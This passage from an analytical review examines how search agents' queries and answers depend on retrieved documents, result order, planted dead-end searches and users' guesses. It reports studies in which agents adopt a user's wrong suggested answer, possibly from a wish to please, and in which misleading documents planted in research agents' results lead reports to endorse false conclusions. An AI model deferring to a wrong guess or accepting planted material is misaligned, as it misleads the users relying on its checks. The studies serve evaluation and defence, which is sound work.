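The analysis was repeated with a different static measure, the scores search systems use to rank results. One score, BM25, reflects matching words, and the other comes from a model that reads the query and the passage together. On the 9,600 observations where both scores were high or both were low, 27.2% of documents were useful only by the causal measure. The correlation was again near zero.

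Both percentages are almost exactly what two unrelated measures would give. In the table, 96.70% of documents have low static utility and 36.85% have a high CTU. If the two properties were independent, the share with both would be

$$0.9670 \times 0.3685 \approx 35.6\%.$$

The observed number of bridge documents exceeds this expectation by 22 out of 23,322. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues do this calculation and acknowledge that the 35.7% largely follows from the lack of correlation. They regard the second static measure as stronger evidence because it spreads documents out more evenly. But the same calculation for that measure gives 27.05%, and the observed figure is 27.16%, so it doesn't add a separate finding either.

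A correlation near zero isn't surprising, because the static measure of utility is so crude. The reader's answers averaged 0.017 in quality with a document and 0.012 without one. Only 3.3% of documents improved an answer, and most of the rest tied at zero, so for most documents low static utility means only that the reader failed both times. The ranking scores don't have this problem, but Mukhopadhyay and colleagues had to exclude 59% of the observations because the two scores disagreed.

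### How much of the causal score is chance?

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report no replays in which nothing was deleted, so we can't tell how many documents would have scored above 1.4 by chance. If deletion had no effect and 36.85% of replays came out worse for unrelated reasons, about 35.6% of documents would still look like bridge evidence, and the correlation would still be close to zero.

Some chance variation is likely even at temperature zero. In *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, Matteson (2026) restarted the same model from re-entered text on maths problems, always taking the most probable token. The output changed within 32 tokens at 22.8% of the closely balanced choices he examined. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues expect such noise not to matter across tens of thousands of observations. That is reasonable for the average score, but noise inflates a count of documents above a threshold.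 The observations also come from at most 1,000 questions, so they are not all independent tests.

The average score was 1.391, slightly below the point of no effect. Deleting a document raised answer quality by 0.02 on average and the quality of the next query by 0.05, while adding 0.13 turns. These averages are small because large changes in both directions mostly cancelled out. A deletion can change answer quality by at most 1, so the reported standard deviation of 0.41 implies that at least 17% of deletions changed it.

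Either noise or real effects would produce this pattern. For example, a passage about the wrong governor could send the agent on a useless search, so deleting it would improve the run. Replaying the unedited runs could distinguish these explanations. If identical replays came out worse nearly 37% of the time, the apparent effect of the bridge documents would be mostly noise. If they almost never came out worse, the experiment would be good evidence that single documents often redirect a search.

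The four-turn limit also distorts the score. If the original run used all four turns, deleting a document can't make the run longer, however important the document was. Almost half of the replays (11,122) reached the limit, where the agent had to give its best guess, and some of them would presumably have continued without it.

The limit also contributed to a misleading trend. Bridge documents made up 22% of the documents in two-turn replays and 42% in four-turn replays. A four-turn replay can't be shorter than its original, so its effort difference is never negative and its score tends to be higher. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found this problem and withdrew their interpretation that harder questions needed more bridge documents.

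The design could also make documents look less important than they are, because each deletion applies to only one search and a later search may return the same passage. Repeated results are common in longer runs. *ITER* (2026) analysed 26,482 runs of a search agent called Tongyi-DeepResearch and found that, on average, only 6.6 of the ten results were new at the third search, and 3.9 from the eighth search onwards. In such a run, deleting a document once might only delay when the agent finds it.

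Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also kept only questions for which a keyword search using the original wording returned every supporting article in the top 50 results. This filter avoids blaming the agent for missing documents it could never reach, but it also removes the questions where a name from an earlier result matters most, because the agent can't find the second article without that name.

Even the Lingle example is less clear than it first appears. Elsewhere in their paper, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues explain that a later passage about Lingle's party was redundant because the agent had read in its first step that she became Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962. If that first search also returned the passage that calls her the sixth governor, deleting that passage would still have left the agent with her name and party.

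Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that a different model would produce different scores. A newer or larger model might be able to name the sixth governor without the passage and search for her party immediately, so the passage would have no effect on its search.

### Which names reach the next query

The second experiment directly examines the proposed mechanism, that bridge documents work by supplying names. If they do, useful names should appear in the next query more often than other names on the page. A name here can be the title of any Wikipedia article that software matched to the text, so it may refer to a person, a place or a topic.

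Mukhopadhyay and colleagues first measure how well each name separates the relevant passages in a step from the others. A passage is relevant if it comes from an article that HotpotQA lists as supporting the answer. Suppose a step has $R$ relevant passages, of which $r$ contain the name, and $N$ others, of which $s$ contain it. With

$$p = \frac{r+0.5}{R+1}, \qquad q = \frac{s+0.5}{N+1},$$

the score, called Observable Entity Relevance, is

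$$\text{OER} = \big(1-e^{-(r+s)/5}\big)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right].$$

The bracket is positive if the name is more common in relevant passages than in the others. The factor in front reduces the score of names that occur in only a few passages, because their estimates are unreliable. For example, a name in two of three relevant passages and one of 17 others has $p = 0.625$ and $q \approx 0.083$. The bracket is about 2.9, the factor about 0.45, and the score about 1.3.

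A name counts as discriminating if it has a positive score and appears in at least one relevant passage. Discriminating names appeared in the agent's next query 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names that appeared only in irrelevant passages. These figures require the query to contain the full title. Counting a match on any significant word from the title raises them to 14.4% and 8.2%. An earlier run on 300 questions gave a similar ratio between the two full-title rates.

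The agent can't see which articles HotpotQA lists, so it isn't just copying whatever names come back. But this comparison doesn't show that it learned the names from the documents, because Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe no step that excludes names already in the question. In the Lingle example, "Hawaii" is likely to be in the relevant passages, and the agent is likely to use it in its next query even if it reads none of them. Words from the question could therefore produce some or all of the difference.

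The paper's own definition of bridge evidence avoids this problem because it requires a name absent from every earlier query. Applying that condition to the names would make the test much stronger. A researcher could also replace "Linda Lingle" in the passage with an invented name and check whether the next query contains it. If it did, the agent must have taken the name from the document, because it couldn't have found it in the question or remembered it from training.

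The results also don't connect the names to the bridge documents. Names in bridge documents appeared in the next query 3.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% for names in documents that weren't useful on either measure. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the many unhelpful names in bridge documents. When they counted only discriminating names, the rate was 5.1% in bridge documents and 6.2% in documents that were useful on both measures. They call this result inconclusive because the 6.2% figure comes from only 321 names and the earlier run had the opposite order. Both comparisons used a stricter CTU threshold of 1.6.

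Logs from other agents show the same kind of overlap between results and queries. In *Agentic Search in the Wild*, Ning, Long and colleagues (2026) studied 14.44 million requests to a search service for research agents. For each query after the first, they checked whether the words added since the previous query had already appeared in search results. On average, 54% of the new words appeared in some earlier result, and 49% in the most recent one. When an agent narrowed its search by adding details, the average share found in any earlier result was 78%.

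Counting only the words that an agent adds to its previous query removes some of the question's influence, but an added word may still come from the question. A larger problem is that results about a topic contain many words the agent might have used anyway, so Ning and colleagues do not claim that the results caused the queries. Comparing each query with the results from an unrelated session on a similar topic would show roughly how much overlap to expect by chance.

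An agent's training also affects how much its search can depend on results. In *A Picture of Agentic Search*, Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026) recorded agents trained with the Search-R1 method on 7,405 HotpotQA questions. The 3-billion-parameter version made only 296 searches in total, so it answered nearly every question without reading any documents. The 7-billion-parameter version made about 18,400. With a simpler ranking of search results, the totals were 284 and about 21,700. The number of searches therefore depended far more on the choice of agent than on the quality of the ranking.

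### Changing every document at once

Researchers can also change the whole range of documents an agent can find. In *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025) restricted an agent's web search to pages from before a cutoff date. They hid a random half of the words in abstracts of papers on major scientific breakthroughs. The agent could search Google and see short extracts from the results to fill in the gaps. The cutoff was three years before the paper's publication, at its publication, or three years after.

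Xian and colleagues scored the completed abstracts by their similarity in meaning to the originals, with 1 as a perfect match. An abstract with its gaps unfilled already scored about 0.66. The average scores for papers from two of the years were:

| Model | 2003: 3 years before | 2003: at publication | 2003: 3 years after | 2015: 3 years before | 2015: at publication | 2015: 3 years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
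| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.764 | 0.689 | 0.677 | 0.659 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.833 | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.944 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.928 |

With the later cut-offs, the agent could have found the paper itself, yet the scores didn't rise consistently. Xian and colleagues also ran a version that hid three quarters of the words. Across both versions, moving the cut-off from three years before publication to three years after raised the average score in six of twelve comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in one. Each year contributed at most about 20 papers and the averages have no margins of error, so many of these differences could be noise. Xian and colleagues conclude that the date had less effect on more capable models. This may be because those models remembered more about famous papers from training and needed the search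 less.

The date restriction had a clearer effect on the agent's reasoning in an example about the Denisovans, an extinct group of humans first reported in 2010. Without a restriction, the agent found detailed information and planned to use it to fill the gaps. When the search was limited to results up to 2004, it returned nothing. The agent then suggested that the discovery might have come later and planned to use general knowledge "available up to 2004" about ancient humans and genetic analysis.

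Switching to its own knowledge was sensible, because the agent's instructions called for that if the results were useless. But the instructions did not limit it to what people knew in 2004. The agent's own knowledge already included the Denisovans, since it named them after an empty search. It seems to have treated a limit on the search tool as a limit on what it was allowed to write, so an empty result changed its plan despite containing no information about the abstract.

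The search restriction may also have let later information through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. For 71% of the questions, at least one page that passed the filter contained major information from after the cut-off, and for 41%, at least one page revealed the answer. In one case, a list of related stories beside a 2016 article mentioned a missile launch in December 2023.

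El Lahib and colleagues then measured how these leaks affected a model's forecasts on 93 questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. The model scored 0.244 without documents and 0.242 with an average of 73.5 pages free of later information. With an average of 4.8 pages that strongly suggested or directly gave the outcome, it scored 0.108. Information about the outcome therefore improved the forecasts far more than the much larger quantity of other text. The improvement would be smaller on typical questions, because El Lahib and colleagues chose these 93 from those where a page revealed the answer.

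## What result order, dead ends and suggested answers do to a search

The order of the results, the searches already in an agent's context, or a guess that the user adds to the question may change how the agent searches, even when the documents it could find stay the same. Xiao and Yu tested all three on ten models, using fictional documents so that the models couldn't rely on memory.

Their program invented names, dates and relationships and turned them into 1,000 collections, or worlds, each with 19 to 29 documents of about 17 words. One of the agent's two tools searches by keyword and returns the titles and nine-word extracts of up to three documents. The other opens a document in full. The program tracks which answer each document supports, so Xiao and Yu could record the agent's searches, the results, the documents it opened and its answers without interpreting its reasoning.

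### Swapping two search results

In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. Three of the 20 documents name Ines Ashdown, the right answer, and two name Maren Morrow. In a logged run, Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for the director and got back, in order, a bulletin naming Morrow, some recollections naming Ashdown and an unrelated document. It opened the bulletin and then the recollections, and replied that the sources conflicted. The paired version of the results page swaps the bulletin and the recollections and is otherwise identical.

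Other language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or declining to choose. Haiku's answer here was graded as declining to choose. An agent counted as adopting the wrong candidate if its answer was graded incorrect and contained that candidate's full name. The table shows the increase in the rate of adopting the wrong candidate when that candidate's document came first instead of second, and how often each model declined to choose.

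| Model | Increase in wrong-candidate adoption (points) | Declined to choose |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 | 27% |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% |

The effect was statistically detectable in every model except Fable 5, which returned many empty responses. Depending on what those responses would have been, its true effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to 28.5 points.

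Xiao and Yu also gave the models all five relevant documents in full, with no searching, and varied which one came first. The rate at which models adopted the wrong candidate changed by at most one point in nine of the ten models, and by 7.5 points in Qwen3-Next. Xiao and Yu suggest that the order of evidence affects answers more when an agent has to search for it.

### Did order override the evidence?

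An agent in the search version has three tool calls. Haiku used them to search once and open two documents, so it had to answer after reading one document for each candidate. The first page doesn't show that Ashdown has three documents in the collection and Morrow only two. The texts don't help much either. When Xiao and Yu showed Haiku 100 pairs of opposing texts without the questions, it could tell the two kinds apart only 59% of the time. In the Stellenbrook example, a reader might reasonably trust a bulletin over somebody's recollections and get the answer wrong.

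So the agent may face a tie. Declining to choose is then defensible, and several models did so in most runs. If a model does choose, the order of the results may determine its choice because nothing else distinguishes the options.

GLM-5's results fit this reading well. The effect of document order looks small for GLM-5 only because the model rarely committed to an answer. Xiao and Yu's percentages imply that with the wrong candidate's document first, it committed in 17 of 198 runs, and at least 15 of those answers adopted the wrong candidate. With the right candidate's document first, it committed in 27 runs, and at most two adopted the wrong one. MiniMax committed far more often but behaved similarly. It adopted the wrong candidate in roughly 138 of 155 committed answers when that candidate's document came first, and in six or seven of 161 when it came second. In the 200 runs with the wrong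 candidate first, MiniMax opened a document supporting the right answer 181 times, but still adopted the wrong candidate in 66% of those 181 runs.

Tie-breaking alone explains Opus 5's behaviour less well. It nearly always chose a candidate, and it avoided the wrong one in about two thirds of runs even when that candidate came first. It may have found more evidence by searching again, since the extracts often include a director's first name and an agent can compare them without opening a document. Opus opened a document for the right candidate in only 58 of these 200 runs, and it never adopted the wrong candidate in those 58. But an agent that opens a document may already favour that candidate, so opening it might not be what prevented the error.

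The comparison with full evidence can't settle the question, because providing all five documents breaks the tie between the candidates as well as changing the search. Three of the documents support one candidate and two support the other.

Order may also have had an effect there that their main measure doesn't capture. With all the evidence supplied, GPT-5.6 Luna gave 141 correct answers out of 200 when a document for the right candidate came first, and 125 out of 200 when one for the wrong candidate did. For GLM-5 the counts were 73 and 60. Neither model adopted the wrong candidate more often when a document for it came first, because the lost correct answers mostly became refusals to choose. These differences of 8 and 6.5 points could be partly chance, or due to the reshuffling of the other documents.

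A better test would keep the search but give the agent good reason to prefer one result. For example, the page could pair dated minutes that name Ashdown with a later article that names Morrow, and the agent could have twenty calls instead of three. If swapping the two results still changed its answer, their order would be overriding the better evidence.

Earlier versions of the experiment provide only weak evidence of what a larger allowance would do. In one, the three-call limit applied to each turn, so an agent could exceed it by making several calls at once. The effect for Opus was 7 points in that version and 36 points in the next, which enforced the limit on every call. But the effect for Haiku was almost the same in both, at 31 and 32 points. The estimated effect was positive for all ten models in every version, though its size depends on the interface.

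Xiao and Yu call the effect anchoring. In the classic test, the anchor is unrelated to the question. For example, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tell a model that a slot machine stopped on 114, then ask it for a pelican's weight. Such numbers clearly shifted the estimates on 67.5% of questions for a small Llama model and 5% for a large Qwen3 model that reasons before answering. A search result, by contrast, is evidence, and its rank can be too, so it is sensible for an agent to break a tie by rank.

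### Position effects in other studies

*Lost in the Middle*, which made position effects famous in 2024, found that GPT-3.5's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points when the one useful document was in the middle of a long prompt. Current models are much less sensitive to position. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put one useful document at five places among 19 randomly chosen ones. On English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

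That result is compatible with Xiao and Yu's. Randomly chosen documents rarely contradict the useful one, so the model has to find the answer but seldom has to choose between conflicting answers. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with extended reasoning, and attributed 38.4% of the improvements to conflicts that the model had failed to reconcile without extended reasoning.

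Order effects can also cancel out in an average. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, tested models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on passages from real search systems. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 71.7% accuracy when the passages most likely to be relevant were in its favoured positions, and 71.0% when passages were shuffled at random. The researchers attribute this to search systems also ranking misleading passages highly, so the favoured positions give both relevant and misleading passages more influence. An engineer who checked only overall accuracy could therefore miss an effect on many individual answers.

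Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, inserted misleading documents at different positions in the search results of agents that write long research reports. They ran 100 tasks and counted the reports that endorsed a particular false conclusion. Averaged over six combinations of software and model, the share was 66.2% with the documents at the front of the results, 65.5% with them spread out and 64.5% with them at the back.

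Rank may have mattered so little because many of the false conclusions concerned studies, methods or events that don't exist. Few ordinary web pages would contradict such a claim, so the search may have returned nothing that conflicted with the misleading result. These agents also gather a lot of material before they write, so even a document ranked tenth can end up in their notes.

Timing had a much larger effect. The agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when the misleading documents arrived before the research began, 44.2% when they arrived during it and 85.5% when they arrived just before the final write-up. This is the opposite of what we would expect if agents gave the most weight to whatever they saw first. Zhu and colleagues suggest that later research can contradict or displace an early document, while one that arrives at the end gets no further checks.

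A false article at the top of the search results can sharply reduce an agent's accuracy, even when the agent can keep searching. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) allowed agents up to 100 rounds of tool calls in a fictional web of thousands of articles. Adding one false article at the top of the first results page cut GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, yet its average number of tool calls barely rose, from 6.5 to 6.6. In a small sample from a single fictional world, people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

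Here the agent could have resolved the conflict, since several truthful articles contradicted the false one. But Shah and Ozgur tested the false article only at the top, so they can't separate the effect of its rank from the effect of its content, and they present anchoring on position as a hypothesis. The content alone may have persuaded the agent, because no truthful article contained a complete answer, while the false one made detailed claims written for the question's topic.

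### Following a dead end

For the second part of their study, Xiao and Yu used questions that take four documents to answer. One question is which organisation the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. The agent has to learn which delegation the curator belonged to, find the delegation's leader, Dagny Hollman, read that she set up an organisation in Harrowgate in 1951, and match that to the founding record of Cobalt Laboratories. Another trail leads from the organising committee through Ilsa Kalvane to Meridian Analytics, a company that has no connection with the answer.

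The agent's context opened with up to ten fabricated searches along the committee trail, and the agent then had 12 tool calls of its own. Xiao and Yu counted a change of strategy if at least one of the agent's own searches returned a page made up mostly of documents from the productive route. With no fabricated searches, every model met this criterion in every run.

Qwen3-Next changed strategy in 23.5% of runs with ten dead-end searches in its context, compared with 87% with a neutral history of similar length. The long history therefore accounts for 13 points of the drop from 100%, and the dead ends account for another 63.5. Two dead-end searches were enough to cause a large drop.

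The other models were much less affected. They still changed strategy in every run with the neutral history, so the history's length alone had no measurable effect on them. The dead end lowered the rate of strategy changes by 17.4 points for GLM-5, 15.0 for Opus 5, and between 3.6 and 8.0 for Haiku 4.5, the two Sonnet models and the two GPT-5.6 models. MiniMax M2.5 showed no drop, although it was the most sensitive to result order, so susceptibility to one of these influences is evidently a poor predictor of susceptibility to another.

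These are failures to learn from the search. Ten searches along one line that haven't found the answer are a reason to try another, so a sensible agent should be at least as willing to change course as one with no history. The instructions may account for part of the effect, however. After the fabricated searches, a message told the agent to "Continue your investigation from where you left off, then answer the question." An agent that reads this after ten searches about the committee has some reason to think the user wants more of the same, while an agent with a neutral history has no such line of search to continue. Repeating the experiment with a message that only restates the question would show how much the wording matters.

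The sunk-cost effect is people's tendency to persist with a failing plan because they have already invested in it. If agents had the same tendency, they should persist more with their own work than with somebody else's. Xiao and Yu described identical steps either as the agent's earlier work or as notes from a previous assistant, and detected no difference in any model. If anything, Qwen3-Next was slightly less willing to abandon the other assistant's steps. This suggests that agents persist because of the content of the earlier searches, perhaps because the names in them supply words for the next query.

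In an exploratory version, the agents did all the searching themselves, but the tool steered their first five searches towards the dead end. Qwen3-Next usually gave up early, and only 25 of its 200 runs reached a sixth, unsteered search. It found the productive route in 24 of those 25. Opus 5 reached the sixth search in all but one run and found the route in 85% of them. For Qwen, the main problem in this version was stopping too soon, which could not have shown up in the experiment with planted searches.

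### When the user suggests an answer

In the third part, the user's question sometimes included a guess. In one world, the user asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. The correct answer is Dagny Vantiel, but in the misleading version the user adds, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" Three documents support each candidate, but records from the time name Vantiel and later ones name Corvane, so a careful reader has grounds to prefer Vantiel. The agent can make up to eight calls.

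The wrong guess lowered Luna's accuracy by 43.5 points and Sol's by 42.0. It had no detectable effect on Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5, which scored one or two points higher with it than without it. Xiao and Yu left out Fable 5 because too many of its responses were missing.

The records show where the search went wrong for the six models that did worse. Each pair of percentages in the table compares runs without a guess to runs with the wrong guess, and an "opposing document" is one that supports the right answer.

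| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Retrieved an opposing document | Opened one | Adopted the wrong answer after opening one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76.0% → 20.5% | 75.5% → 20.5% | 19% → 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 75.5% → 34.5% | 75.5% → 33.0% | 1% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 75.5% → 66.0% | 58.0% → 25.5% | 2% → 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 75.5% → 75.0% | 74.5% → 67.5% | 23% → 45% |
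| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 75.5% → 75.3% | 75.5% → 73.7% | 1% → 25% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75.3% → 75.4% | 75.3% → 74.4% | 5% → 18% |

Luna and Sol mostly failed to retrieve the opposing documents. When they did retrieve one, they almost always opened it and seldom adopted the user's guess afterwards. Qwen3-Next usually had an opposing document among its results but didn't open it. Haiku and GLM-5 opened such documents about as often as before, and MiniMax slightly less often, but all three then adopted the guess more often.

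The last column compares different sets of runs, because the guess affects which runs open a document. Luna's fall from 19% to 12%, for example, doesn't mean that the wrong guess improved how it reads documents.

Luna's queries help explain why it found so little opposing evidence. The wrong candidate's name appeared in 14% of them when the user offered no guess and in 79% when the user did. A keyword search for "Maren Corvane" favours documents that contain her name, which are the ones that credit her. Xiao and Yu can't tell whether Luna was selecting evidence that supported the guess or only repeating the user's words in a keyword search. A search engine that matched meanings might return documents about both authors for the same query, which might make the failure much smaller.

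Looking up the suggested name is a natural way to check it, but this check can fail, and research on rule discovery helps to explain why. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted a game from a 1960 psychology experiment for eleven model configurations. A model sees three numbers, such as −9, 55 and −71, that obey a hidden rule. It guesses the rule, proposes three new numbers, is told whether they obey the hidden rule, and repeats this up to 45 times.

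Suppose the hidden rule is that all the numbers are odd, and the model guesses that the middle number must be the largest. If it tests 3, 9, 5, which fits its guess, the "yes" it receives won't show that the guess is wrong. Testing 9, 5, 3, which breaks its guess, would also get a "yes" and so prove the guess wrong. All eleven configurations ran more tests that fit their guesses, with between 0.14 and 0.72 guess-breaking tests for every one that fit. The configurations that tried to break their guesses more often tended to find the rule more often.

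A test that fits the guess can still refute it. In this example, 2, 9, 4 also has its largest number in the middle, but the answer would be "no" because two of the numbers are even. A keyword search has no equivalent of that "no". If the agent searches for Corvane's name, it gets documents about her whether or not she wrote the tables. The habit of running tests that fit the guess is therefore riskier in Xiao and Yu's worlds than in the number game.

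Some deference is reasonable, since a user who offers a guess may know something. A correct guess from the user raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points, and Luna, which lost the most from a wrong guess, also gained the most from a right one. It seems to rely heavily on the user's suggestion in both cases, even though the user says they are unsure and asks it to check. When the agents had to state their own guess before searching, the effects were smaller, between −6.0 and 9.5 points. But those guesses differed in content and were not all wrong, so the comparison doesn't show that models give users' guesses more weight than their own. Xiao and Yu consider their results compatible with confirmation bias, trust in the user or a wish to please.

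### Telling the agent to look for opposing evidence

One remedy for an agent that neglects opposing evidence is to tell it to look for some. In the runs with a wrong guess, Xiao and Yu told the agent either to search for evidence against its leading hypothesis before answering or to open at least one source supporting each candidate it had seen. The table gives the changes, in points, compared with runs that had the wrong guess and no instruction.

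| Model | Search for opposing evidence: opened it | Search for opposing evidence: accuracy | Read both sides: opened opposing evidence | Read both sides: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +34.0 | +30.0 | +20.0 | +16.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +39.5 | +40.0 | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | +22.5 | +23.0 | +4.0 | +1.5 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | +30.1 | +0.5 | +11.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +7.0 | −10.5 | +4.0 | −12.5 |
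| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

The instruction to search worked well for Luna and Sol, whose problem was not finding the opposing documents. Sol recovered nearly all its lost accuracy. Telling them to read both sides helped about half as much, possibly because that instruction covers only candidates the agent has already seen. An agent that has searched for Corvane may not have come across Vantiel.

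GLM-5 improved by 30.1 points while opening almost no additional opposing evidence, so the instruction must have changed how it searched or reasoned in some other way. The gain is larger than the 21.2-point drop from the wrong guess, so the instruction probably fixed mistakes that the guess didn't cause.

MiniMax M2.5 opened more opposing evidence and became 10.5 points less accurate. It already had trouble acting on what it read, so giving it more to read may not have addressed the problem. The instruction to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis could also have backfired. If MiniMax had come to favour Vantiel after reading her documents, the instruction would have sent it back to the documents about Corvane. Xiao and Yu don't test this explanation, and they describe the comparison as exploratory.

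They also tested the instructions only when the user's guess was wrong. An instruction to argue against the leading answer might do harm when the user is right, or use up calls when there is no guess. A developer would need figures for both cases before adding either instruction to every prompt.

Jhaveri and colleagues adapted two remedies from research on people. In one prompt, they asked the model to take a property of its last test and propose numbers with the opposite property. In the other, they asked it to describe two complementary rules, one for the numbers that fit and one for those that don't. They report that these prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the averages for the six configurations that reason at length before answering. Across all eleven configurations, the success rates they list average about 32% without the prompts and 39% with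 them.

For the five configurations without extended reasoning, thinking in opposites raised average success from 19% to 25%, while describing two rules lowered it to 13%. Extended reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success from 33% to 41%, even though the ratio of tests that went against its guess to tests that fit it fell from 0.50 to 0.14. As with GLM-5, answers improved without a greater effort to find opposing evidence.

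Models can also learn the habit in training. Jhaveri and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters on tests it had proposed when told to think in opposites. The model then did better, without that prompt, on a different puzzle in which the player works out which objects switch on a machine. It also got better at correcting its own mistakes in mathematics. With up to five retries, it solved 60% of the problems in a 2025 competition set, up from 33% before the training. A 32-billion-parameter version improved from 73% to 80%, but that gain could be due to chance.

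Zhu and colleagues told agents doing long research tasks to treat everything they retrieved as unverified until other sources supported it, and to qualify or leave out weakly supported claims. Across three models in the research software DeerFlow, this instruction cut the share of reports that endorsed the false conclusion from 60–76% to 37–57%. Adding a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered the share further for two of the models. For the third, Intern-S1-Pro, the share was 62% with both the instruction and the checker, higher than with the instruction alone (57%) or the checker alone (58%). The checker searched the same contaminated collection as the original agent, so it could find the misleading documents again and accept them as confirmation.

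## How early steps, written plans and stored memories hold later steps in place

Xiao and Yu's planted dead ends kept some agents on a line of investigation they hadn't chosen, but an agent can also settle into one by itself. If one run on the slow web service happens to open the caching notes first and another opens a database log, each agent's next search returns more about the subject it started with. After five steps, the two contexts contain different evidence, and each agent has good reason to continue as it began, though neither has made a reasoning mistake.

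Stability is separate from correctness in such runs. If ten runs all attribute a fault to the cache when the real cause is a missing index, they are stable but wrong, and their agreement makes the wrong answer look more trustworthy. Ten runs that give five different causes are unstable, though some of them may be right.

### Do agents settle early?

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked inside a model for signs that repeated runs had settled. They had Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, answer 100 HotpotQA questions ten times each, with enough randomness for the runs to differ. At each step, they recorded the hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that one layer of the network computes at the last token. For each question, they averaged the cosine similarity between these lists over all pairs of runs. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.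 They compared this average with the variation in run length, measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean.

At step 4, the correlation between hidden-state similarity and the spread of run lengths was $-0.35$ across 94 questions, so questions with more similar hidden states tended to have runs of more similar length. The relationship is modest, accounting for about 12% of the variation, but it had the same direction in two other models and on a second set of questions.

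Much of the link between hidden states and run length seems to come from the search results. Runs that had read similar text also had similar lengths, with a correlation of $-0.63$, and once Mehta and Datta controlled for the overlap in text, the hidden states no longer detectably predicted length. The link was also absent on the harder half of the questions. Shared results lead to similar internal states and similar next steps, so the feedback loop could produce this pattern without the agent separately committing to a course.

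Similar states didn't indicate correct answers either. The average similarity was 0.90 for the 62 questions that the agent nearly always got right and 0.93 for 21 questions that it nearly always got wrong, usually with the same answer. That difference could easily be chance.

Mehta and Datta also added an instruction at step 3 telling the agent to commit to a reasoning strategy. They compared this with adding neutral filler of the same length and with the standard agent. The variation in run length was 0.095 with the instruction, 0.132 with the filler and 0.112 with neither. Variation was therefore 28% lower with the instruction than with the filler and 15% lower than with the standard agent, but the 15% difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the filler and 92.3% with neither, and the difference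 between the instruction and the filler could be chance.

None of this shows that the agents committed too soon. Commitment is premature if an agent settles on a course before seeing evidence that should change it, and then fails to change. The experiment contained no such evidence. A direct test would replay runs from step 4 and include in the next results a document that refutes the agent's current answer. If runs whose states had converged ignored the document more often than the others, that would be a sign of premature commitment. The steady accuracy doesn't show that the instruction is safe, because an agent whose first reading is usually right loses little by sticking to it. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction generally, since it could reinforce a wrong interpretation.

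### Locking on to one of two options

In a simpler experiment, an agent got new evidence only about the peer it chose. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, had the agent hand arithmetic questions to one of two peers. Peer A answered correctly 60% of the time and peer B 50%, but the agent had to learn this from their results. Before each of 50 rounds, it saw how often it had used each peer and how well that peer had done.

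Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 each did this 30 times. The agent usually settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs that peer was B. For comparison, Choi and colleagues ran the classical algorithm UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to the estimated success rate of any option it has rarely tried. UCB mostly chose A but kept testing B.

A simple rule shows how the trap works. Suppose an agent tries each peer once and from then on always picks the one with the better record. The chance that A fails its first question and B gets its first one right is

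$$0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2.$$

A's success rate is then zero out of one. B's can fall but can never reach zero, so the agent never goes back to A. In at least a fifth of runs, an agent following this rule stays with the worse peer forever. Its later observations can't correct the mistake because they are all about B.

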